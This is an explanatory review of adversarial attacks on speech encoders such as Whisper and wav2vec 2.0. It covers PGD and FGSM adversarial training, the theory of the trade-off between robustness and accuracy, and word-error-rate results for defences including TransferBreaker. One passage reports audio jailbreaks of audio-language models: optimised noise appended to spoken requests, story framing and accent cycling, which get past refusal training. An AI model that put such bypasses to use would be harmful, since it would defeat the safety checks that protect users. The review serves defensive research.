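# What adversarial training costs a speech encoder: transcription accuracy, audio understanding and compute

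## Speech encoders, adversarial audio and robust training

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns recorded sound into a sequence of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that another program can use to write a transcript, recognise a speaker or answer a question about the recording. Small, deliberately computed changes to the sound can corrupt these features and mislead any program that uses them. One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes such changes during training and teaches the network to give the right output despite them. This can make the network less accurate on ordinary recordings, and it always takes extra computing time.

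### From waveform to transcript or language model

Whisper, a transcription model from OpenAI, encodes speech in the usual steps. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The audio is cut into 30-second segments and resampled to 16,000 measurements a second, so each segment starts as 480,000 numbers. These are converted into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Two convolution layers halve the 3,000 columns to 1,500, and a stack of Transformer layers (32 in the largest model) mixes information across the whole segment. The encoder outputs one feature vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. A second network, the decoder, uses the vectors to generate the transcript piece by piece.

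The encoder in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram and produces about 49 vectors a second. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, whereas wav2vec 2.0 is first trained on audio alone. This training masks about half of the time steps, and the network learns to pick the true content of each gap from a set that also contains decoys. The developer then adds a linear output layer and fine-tunes the network on transcribed speech. Fine-tuning uses the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which scores a prediction for each time step and doesn't require the timing of each character.

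An audio-language model puts a large language model where Whisper has its text decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) treats this as the third generation of speech recogniser, after wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The encoder's vectors don't match those the language model takes as input, so a small adapter network converts them. *Whisper-AuT* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system from Salesforce, which averages neighbouring Whisper vectors to get 750 per segment, expands each from 1,280 numbers to 3,584, and passes them to a language model with seven billion parameters.

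Many developers build speech models on an existing encoder. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, list Whisper as the encoder in Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) describes Voxtral's encoder as based on Whisper-large-v3. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, and training a replacement can take a lot of data and compute. Qwen3-Omni's developers trained their own encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, whereas Qiu and colleagues adapted Whisper to music and environmental sound in about 23 hours on eight GPUs. Reuse lets an attacker download much the same encoder that a product uses, but it also means that one hardened public encoder could in principle protect many products.

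Whisper was trained to produce text, but its features also contain much information besides the words. Jo and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that receive only the frozen features, on 15 tasks. With features from Whisper-Small, the probes correctly identified the emotion in 59% of clips from CREMA-D, a set of acted speech, and the sound in 95% of clips from ESC-10, a set of environmental recordings. The language model attached to the same encoder scored 28% and 50%. A defence could therefore destroy information in the features while barely changing the full model's answers, because the model was already making little use of that information.

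### Adversarial audio

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to make a model fail. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner computed such changes for DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. They could make it transcribe a phrase they chose, transcribe music as speech, or output silence when given speech. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues shaped the perturbation so that the original sound masks it in human hearing, and a listening study confirmed that it was effectively imperceptible.

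*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation for how an inaudible change can have such a large effect. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight, of average size *m*, and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. One second of audio sampled at 16,000 samples per second gives the attacker 16,000 shifts that add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. For equal weights, that makes it about 126 times weaker over that second. Real encoders are not linear, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a recogniser can cope with street noise and still fail on a faint hiss crafted by an attacker.

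The same weakness can affect safety training in audio-language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak. In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio to reason about safety before answering, and it then complied with none of the plainly spoken harmful requests in their test. Appending three seconds of optimised noise to the request raised the rate of harmful answers to 26%, and longer noise raised it to 90%. The noise moved the model's internal activations only slightly, but in at least 74% of cases this was enough to change the first word of the reply from refusal to agreement. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this drift defeats the safety training. Because their noise follows the request, it is more conspicuous than a faint overlay on the speech.

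Optimised noise is also only one kind of jailbreak. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models with attacks that don't use it. Wrapping the request in a story succeeded 38% of the time, and trying many accents, emotions and languages until one worked succeeded 46% of the time. A more robust encoder would probably not stop the story attack, because the attack is in the words themselves and these already arrive intact.

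### Measuring errors and loudness

Word error rate (WER) compares a model's transcript with a reference transcript. It counts the words that the model substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*) and divides by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the reference has 20 words and the model gets one wrong and leaves another out, the WER is 2/20, or 10%. Extra words in the output count as errors but don't lengthen the reference, so the WER can exceed 100%. A model that outputs 30 wrong words for a 20-word sentence has a WER of 150%.

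A rise in word error rate (WER) from 10% to 12% can look small or large depending on whether it is reported as two percentage points or as a 20% relative increase. wav2vec 2.0 reached a WER of 1.8% on the easier test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. One extra percentage point would increase its errors by more than half, but would add only 5% to the errors of a recogniser at 20%. Plain WER also counts harmless differences in spelling or spacing as errors. When Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring, WER fell by up to half on several datasets. Figures from papers with different text rules are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare two models within one paper.

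For the size of a perturbation, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the disturbance:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\ \text{decibels (dB)}$$

A higher decibel figure means a fainter perturbation. The perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's energy at 27 dB and about 1/160, roughly three times as much, at 22 dB. In *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), recordings perturbed at 27 dB scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility and had a slight hiss that a listener might notice in the pauses.

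Other researchers set the perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, as a cap on each audio sample. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tried caps from 0.0001 to 0.2 on networks that identify speakers. The SNR that a cap produces, in decibels, depends on how loud the speech is. If a waveform runs from −1 to 1 and the perturbation uses a full cap of 0.001 on every sample, speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 has an SNR of 34 dB. Quieter speech, at 0.01, has an SNR of 20 dB, so the same cap is a much harsher test.

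### White-box and transferred attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute exactly how each audio sample affects the error. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transferred attack.

Adversarial perturbations transfer very well from a public model to models fine-tuned from it. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public recognisers, including versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the fine-tuned models with perturbations computed only on the originals. The attacks raised average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

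Perturbations do not always transfer between unrelated models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that those computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which both learn from unlabelled audio, did not transfer to Whisper-small. Likely reasons, according to the paper, include Whisper's spectrogram input and its decoder, which can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted stretch of sound. The danger is therefore probably greatest for models derived from publicly downloadable weights, such as audio-language models with a Whisper encoder.

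### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its standard form. They worked on images, but the formula carries over to sound:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

Here *x* is a recording, *y* the correct output, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a perturbation δ can cause without changing any sample by more than ε. The outer minimization selects the weights that make this worst-case loss lowest on average over the training data. If the resulting value is low, the network resists every perturbation within the ε limit, however an attacker finds it. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the strength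 of this guarantee depends on how closely the search approximates it.

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training data it runs as follows:

1. Start from a recording with a perturbation of zero, or a random one within the budget.
2. Run the perturbed recording through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every audio sample, which shows whether raising or lowering that sample makes the output worse.
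3. Move every sample a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Where the total change to a sample now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights so that the loss on the perturbed recording falls.

The perturbations for the next batch are computed with the updated weights, so they always target the current network. Nafez and colleagues used ten steps in training, each a quarter of the budget. Ten such steps could move a sample by two and a half times the budget, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit. They trained at 22 dB, a larger budget than the 27 dB they used for testing, reasoning that training perturbations need not be inaudible and that a larger budget makes up for a short search. Most of the extra training time comes from the steps, because each one takes a forward and a backward pass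 through the network and the weights are updated only once per batch.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the one-step version. It computes the gradient once and shifts every sample by the full budget. This takes far less compute, but it treats the loss as a linear function of the audio, so it can miss worse perturbations that a longer search would find.

Noise augmentation trains a recogniser on audio with random noise, reverberation or speed changes, without searching for the perturbations that cause errors. This prepares the recogniser for conditions it will meet in use, but it is a poor defence against an optimised attack. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random noise with adversarial training on images of handwritten digits. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the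 same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while a larger network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

For speech, the common recipe is standard adversarial fine-tuning, which runs adversarial training on an already pretrained model. In experiments by Nafez and colleagues, it cut average WER under transferred attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. Against white-box attacks, the fine-tuned models still had WERs between 54% and 62% in the four cases they tested, so the protection is partial. Joshi and colleagues also say that adversarial training generalises poorly to kinds of attack absent from training.

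There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues cite one team, Alexos and colleagues (2025), that applied PGD training to harmful spoken requests and improved safety more than ordinary alignment did. Huang and colleagues used a one-step min-max method that perturbs the model's internal representations instead of the audio. It cut harmful answers under the three-second noise attack from 26% to 1%, with no loss on spoken mathematics and biology questions, but they did not test transcription or emotion recognition. Most measurements of the drawbacks of robustness come from defences of transcribers and classifiers, and may not apply to jailbreak defences.

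"Adversarial training" also refers to methods in which a second network, a discriminator, learns to distinguish real audio from generated audio, or one speaker's features from another's, while the first network learns to make the discriminator fail. These methods do not compute a worst-case perturbation of the input, so their effects on accuracy are not evidence of how min-max adversarial training affects accuracy.

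Adversarial training can affect a speech encoder in four ways. Word error rate (WER) may rise on clean speech, meaning ordinary recordings that no attacker has altered, because the network loses some sensitivity to fine detail as it becomes more stable. The effect on noisy speech is less clear, since the same stability might help. The features may also lose information about the speaker, the emotion or background sounds, which a transcription test would not detect. Finally, adversarial training requires extra compute, regardless of the other three effects.

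## Why robust training can raise errors on ordinary speech

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the waveform. But a faint burst of sound can be all that separates one word from another, and a network that no longer responds to it will get more words wrong. The loss of accuracy depends on how strongly the training suppresses sensitivity and on how much of the information in speech is in faint sounds.

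### A penalty on sensitivity

A network's response to a very small perturbation is close to linear. Let *gᵢ* be the gradient of the loss with respect to sample *i* of the recording, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that sample increases. For a perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

With a cap of ε on each sample, the most harmful choice is the FGSM step, which shifts every sample by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Every term then adds ε|*gᵢ*|:

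$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|$$

The worst-case loss is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues prove a general version of this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They also show that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed examples amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of ε/2 times that sum. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues uses only perturbed examples, so its penalty has weight ε. Nafez and colleagues derive the same expression for speech recognisers.

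Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contains 160,000 samples. If the gradients have a mean absolute value of 0.001, their absolute values sum to 160, and multiplying by ε = 0.002 gives a penalty of 0.32. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct word pieces, a rise of 0.32 cuts their typical probability by about 27%, for example from 0.90 to 0.65.

Training lowers the sum of the clean loss and the penalty, so the clean loss can rise if the penalty falls by more. If flatter responses cut the penalty from 0.32 to 0.10 and raise the clean loss by 0.05, the total still falls by 0.17.

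These figures are only illustrative, because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows and the true worst case can be higher. In experiments on images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated, and that penalising gradients directly also protected networks against multi-step attacks. Nafez and colleagues justify the linear approximation partly by that result and partly by the faintness of their 27 dB test perturbations. Their training perturbations, at 22 dB, could move each sample about 1.8 times as far, so the approximation is rougher there. The sum also need not grow in proportion to the length of the input. In freshly initialised image networks, the typical gradient shrinks as the input gets larger, so the sum grows only with the square root of the input size.

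The penalty is largest for faint cues. Suppose that two words differ only in a cue whose waveform never exceeds an amplitude *a*, and that a linear recogniser must move its score by *M* to tell them apart. The absolute values of its gradients must then sum to at least *M*/*a*, so a fainter cue needs a steeper response. An attacker who can change each audio sample by up to ε can therefore shift the score by at least *M*ε/*a*. With ε = 0.002, this shift is at least a tenth of *M* for a cue of amplitude 0.02. For a cue of amplitude 0.003, it is at least two thirds of *M*, which is enough to cross the midpoint between the two words. Robust training therefore pushes the recogniser to rely on loud cues. This doesn't reduce accuracy when a loud cue also identifies the word, but it causes errors when only a faint cue does.

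Results on images fit this account. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept training networks after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy sometimes improved further, but the gradients grew considerably and robustness fell sharply. The size of the budget also matters, as expected if ε is the weight on the penalty. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger training budget cut the best clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack by only 0.2 points. Some of the clean accuracy lost in speech experiments could likewise come from training at a larger budget than the one used for testing.

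### Arguments for an unavoidable trade-off

The linear calculation explains why a network might give up accuracy, but a better network might not have to. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which every classifier has to. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the classifier receives two kinds of feature:

- One robust feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95, and −*y* otherwise.
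- Each of *d* fragile features is a random draw from a bell curve with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single fragile feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will use this average because it is more accurate than the robust feature, which is right 95% of the time. An attacker who can shift each fragile feature by 0.06, a small fraction of its natural variation, can move the mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the robust feature.

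Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − *q* or more has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,q$$

With *p* = 0.95 this bound is 19*q*, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate in both cases. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the problem.

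Speech might also contain many weakly predictive features. A Whisper-style spectrogram has 8,000 values per second, and a recogniser could combine weak cues from many of them. Tsipras and colleagues also suggest that attacks transfer between models because separately trained models rely on the same fragile features. Some attacks fail to transfer between unrelated speech encoders, but this is at most weak evidence against such shared features in speech.

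*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error rate under attack exactly into two parts. The natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs, and the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. In the paper's example, the correct label alternates along a line in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring strip, so its error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it does better than the perfect classifier under attack and worse on unaltered inputs.

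For two-class problems they also prove a bound:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^{*}_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_{\phi}(f) - R^{*}_{\phi}\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(f(x')\,f(x)/\lambda\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the error of classifier *f* under attack and the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. φ is a smooth loss that replaces counting mistakes, *R*φ is its average on clean data, and the asterisk marks the lowest achievable value. ψ⁻¹ is an increasing function that converts excess loss into excess errors. The last term is large when a small perturbation changes the classifier's output, and the positive number λ sets its weight. The TRADES training method minimises a clean loss plus this stability term. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the accurate, fragile classifier, and a very small λ leads to the classifier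 that always gives the same answer.

The bound lets a developer choose how much weight to give stability relative to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a real dataset forces a choice between them, since one classifier could make both terms small. Giving stability too much weight can even lower both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with TRADES and increased the stability weight sixfold. Clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%, but a larger network lost nothing on either measure.

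### Separated classes and limited data

Yang and colleagues deny that the trade-off is inherent. They call a dataset *r*-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and they show that such a dataset has a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. A perturbation of size *r* moves an input at most *r* away from its own class. Every other class started at least 2*r* away, so it is still at least *r* away, and the correct class remains at least as close as any other.

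Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, where attacks can usually change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.031, the closest test and training images from different classes differed by 0.220 in at least one pixel value. The other three datasets also had gaps well above 2ε, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap because bell curves extend indefinitely, and the proof requires perturbations large enough to swap the two class means. Yang and colleagues consider both conditions unrealistic for images.

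This proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, since the nearest-example rule requires knowing every possible member of every class. In practice, robust networks fit their training data but generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.5% on new ones, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and also improved its accuracy under attack.

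Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, also blame limited data. They reason that a perturbation too small for a person to notice doesn't change the right answer, so a solution that is both accurate and robust exists. But that solution may be more complicated than a fragile one and take more examples to learn. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that adding examples with correct labels can increase error even in linear regression.

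A simple case of this argument has three inputs, A, B and C, and an output that is a weighted sum of them. The true weights of A and B are 1 and 0. The only training example involves C, so fitting it with the smallest possible weights gives A and B a weight of zero. Robust training then adds a correctly labelled, perturbed example in which A and B both rise by one unit. The true output rises by 1, and the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 for both A and B. The weight of A is now closer to its true value, but the weight of B, which was correct, is now wrong. If B has more than three times the variance of A in ordinary data, the average squared error on clean inputs rises.

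One remedy is robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large amount of unlabelled data and the robust model then trains on those labels as well. This provably removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in noiseless linear regression, and on CIFAR-10 it improved both over plain adversarial training. Unlabelled speech is plentiful, so speech developers could easily try it.

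The explanations differ on whether more data would remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict remains even with infinite data, whereas the one that Raghunathan and colleagues describe fades as data are added. Image experiments don't settle the matter. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrink as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and hurt when data were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such harm on the digits and attributed the difference to how the networks were initialised.

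Whatever its cause, the loss of accuracy on clean images has persisted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust image classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four test settings, and only two robust models were more accurate on clean images than their ordinary counterparts.

Recent theory has mostly refined these positions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still traces the trade-off to features that predict the label but break under small perturbations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, says that a robust feature must remain predictive after the allowed perturbation. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes that models should rely on the causes of the label instead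 of shortcuts. That may help when recording conditions change, which is the kind of robustness the paper addresses. It's less promising against an optimised perturbation of speech, because a consonant that is genuinely part of a word can still be faint enough for an attacker to mask.

### How close together speech sounds lie

The separation argument may not hold for speech. None of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues measured contains audio, and simply repeating their measurement on recordings would be misleading. Even two recordings of the same word differ greatly when compared sample by sample, because timing, pitch and background vary. So the closest pair of differently labelled recordings in a dataset would probably be far apart, even if a speaker could easily produce a closer pair.

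Removing the *f* from a recording of "fin" leaves "in". The two versions differ by at most the peak amplitude of the *f*. If that peak is no higher than 2ε, a third version with the *f* at half strength is within ε of both. A recogniser can give this third version only one transcript, so the recogniser can't be both accurate and robust on the original pair. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the general point that a classifier without training errors must change its output very steeply wherever examples of different classes are very close together.

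Nafez and colleagues cap the perturbation in each recording at a level set by the recording's average power. The cap is 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level at 27 dB and 7.9% at 22 dB. The two readings therefore stop being separable when the sound that distinguishes them peaks below about 9% of the root-mean-square level at 27 dB, or 16% at 22 dB. Only very weak consonants are that quiet, but because the cap is the same throughout the recording, a perturbation that is negligible under a loud vowel can drown out a weak *f* or *th*.

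Many other contrasts, such as "bat" and "pat", involve louder differences in timing and voicing and are probably far enough apart. A recogniser should then be able to be both accurate and robust on most speech, and most of the extra errors would come from limited data and imperfect training. In standard adversarial fine-tuning, a developer may have only about 30 hours of speech with which to make a pretrained model robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) found that with only 20 or 50 training images, adversarial training could lower even accuracy under attack, which it is meant to improve, although the attacks were blur and lighting changes rather than small shifts to every pixel.

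If robust training does harm mainly through the loss of faint cues, the harm should be greatest on clean speech, because noise already masks those cues in noisy recordings. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) reports an early result that fits this pattern, in which WER rose slightly on clean speech and fell on noisy speech.

### What sequence output adds

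Nafez and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to achieve in a transcriber than in an image classifier, because a transcriber produces a sequence of words rather than one answer per image. Whisper chooses from more than 50,000 word pieces at each step, and they believe that resisting every small perturbation over a long output constrains the model too much. An earlier paper on audio CAPTCHAs, *Attacks as Defenses* (2022), also lists sequence output and model complexity among the factors that make speech recognisers easier to attack. It is still only a hypothesis that these features worsen the loss of accuracy on clean speech.

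Length alone shouldn't raise word error rate (WER). If a recogniser gets each word right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it transcribes a 50-word passage perfectly 61% of the time. If per-word accuracy falls to 98.5%, that drops to 47%, but WER rises only from 1% to 1.5%, as it would for a passage of any length. A longer recording doesn't weaken the attack on each word either, because the cap applies to each audio sample separately and so allows the full shift during every word.

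Error propagation is a better reason for concern. Whisper's decoder generates each word piece partly from its own earlier output, so one mistake can cause another. Suppose the error rate is 2% after a correct word and 30% after a wrong one, which gives an overall rate of about 2.8%. If robust training raises the 2% to 3%, the overall rate rises to 4.1%, an increase of 1.3 points instead of one. CTC models don't feed their output back in, so their mistakes stay local. The effect of propagation can be far larger under attack. Nafez and colleagues describe Whisper falling into repetition loops or writing fluent text unrelated to the audio, such as subtitle credits in place of a sentence about a late train. But slightly blurred features on clean audio may not trigger these failures.

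Context can also correct errors. "Two" and "too" sound identical, so a recogniser uses the surrounding words to choose between them. It can do the same when robust training has made the encoder less sensitive to a faint consonant, at least in predictable sentences. Context helps less with names, numbers and isolated commands, so robust training might add more errors there.

The effect of a large vocabulary is also uncertain. In Bunzel's figures for images, the average clean loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, at the same perturbation budget. When only identical network designs are compared, the losses are 7.9 and 14.0 points. The loss may be larger on CIFAR-100 because more of its classes are similar to each other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gives the example of dog breeds, where the sensitivity needed to tell similar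 animals apart also makes the classifier easier to fool. But CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, so scarce data could explain the difference. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the loss was 8.5 points, though at half the perturbation budget. Vocabulary size may also matter less in transcription, because the preceding words rule out most of the 50,000 options.

Nafez and colleagues' speech results don't support the strong form of the hypothesis, that large vocabularies and propagating errors are the main cause of lost clean accuracy. If they were, Whisper should lose more than CTC models, which spell words out in characters. Averaged over the study's three languages, standard adversarial fine-tuning added 2.6 points of clean WER to the two Whisper models and 5.1 to the two CTC models. The models also differ in size and pretraining, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis.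 A cleaner test would attach both kinds of output to the same encoder and compare how much clean accuracy each loses on isolated words and full sentences.

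## Word error rate on clean speech

Nafez and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how adversarial training affects ordinary transcription. They trained four speech recognisers in three languages with and without perturbed audio. They designed the perturbations to cause transcription errors, not jailbreaks, as did the other studies that report word error rate (WER) before and after a defence.

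### Four models in three languages

The four models are Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo, XLSR (a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0) and MMS-1B (a recogniser with a billion parameters that covers more than 1,000 languages). Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic and tested it on about four hours. The speech comes from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud in varied recording conditions, so some of the recordings treated as clean are probably noisy.

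Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 12 combinations of model and language in three ways, each with four passes over the data. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the original recordings. Standard adversarial fine-tuning adds a perturbed copy of each recording, made with ten PGD steps at 22 dB, and weights the loss on this copy four times as heavily as the loss on the original. TransferBreaker, the method they propose, relies mainly on perturbations computed using the public model. For the test, they attacked the public models with 50 steps at a fainter 27 dB and ran the fine-tuned models on the resulting audio.

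| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | Extra errors per 100 words | Relative increase | WER under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | – | – | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 3.9 | 24% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 2.5 | 15% | 27.8% |

In a transcript of 1,000 words, that is about 164 errors after ordinary fine-tuning, 203 after standard adversarial fine-tuning and 189 after TransferBreaker.

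The robust models still transcribe clean speech more accurately than the public models did before fine-tuning. The public models' average clean WER was 24.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 8.1 percentage points, TransferBreaker by 5.6 and standard adversarial fine-tuning by 4.2. A developer who chooses the standard defence therefore loses about half of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning on the 30 hours of speech would have brought.

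Standard adversarial fine-tuning raised WER by 3.3 points in Polish, where it ordinarily averages 10%, and by 4.7 points in Arabic, where it ordinarily averages 24%. The absolute increase was larger in Arabic, the harder language, but the relative increase was larger in Polish, at 33% compared with 19%. Portuguese falls between them on both measures. The 3.9 points and the 24% suggest the rough size of the loss, but a developer can't safely apply either figure to a new language.

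The increase in clean WER from the standard defence ranged from 0.3 points for Whisper-large-v3-turbo to 6.6 points for wav2vec 2.0, both in Portuguese. TransferBreaker had a lower clean WER than the standard defence in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, rose from 4.3% to 5.7% with standard adversarial fine-tuning and to 5.2% with TransferBreaker. The increase with standard adversarial fine-tuning is a third, somewhat more than the increase in WER. The robust models therefore get more words wrong, and the average wrong word is probably also a little further from the correct spelling.

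Nafez and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the training would have taken too much compute. If the four hours of test speech contain 25,000 words and errors are independent, a WER of 16% has a sampling error of roughly 0.25 points. Chance could then explain the increase of 0.3 points, even before allowing for variation between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the average increase of 3.9 points, since clean WER rose in all 12 combinations.

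### Protection against different attackers

TransferBreaker cuts errors under transferred attack by 70%, compared with 54% for the standard defence. But the remaining WER of 27.8% is higher than the public models' WER on clean speech before fine-tuning.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning adds 3.9 errors per 100 words on clean recordings and removes 49.8 on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the recordings. For TransferBreaker, which adds 2.5 and removes 64.8, the threshold is just under 4%. Few transcription services are likely to see attacks that often, so for most of them either defence is worthwhile only if errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones. That's plausible, because a reader of the transcript has no way to notice when Whisper invents a fluent sentence.

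TransferBreaker does no better than the standard defence against an attacker who has the fine-tuned model's weights. In these white-box attacks on Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese, WER was 54.5% to 61.0% with TransferBreaker and 54.1% to 61.6% with the standard defence. Undefended versions of these models reach 84% to 110% even under a transferred attack.

An attacker who knows the defence but doesn't have the weights falls between these two cases. Such an attacker can apply TransferBreaker to the same public model with other data and compute perturbations on this surrogate. When Nafez and colleagues did this with audiobook recordings, WER averaged 43.1% for models defended by TransferBreaker and 45.0% for models with the standard defence. Training the surrogate on the same recordings as the target strengthened the attack, raising WERs to between 45% and 53%, still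 eight or nine points below the white-box figures. Most of TransferBreaker's advantage therefore disappears when the attacker imitates the defence.

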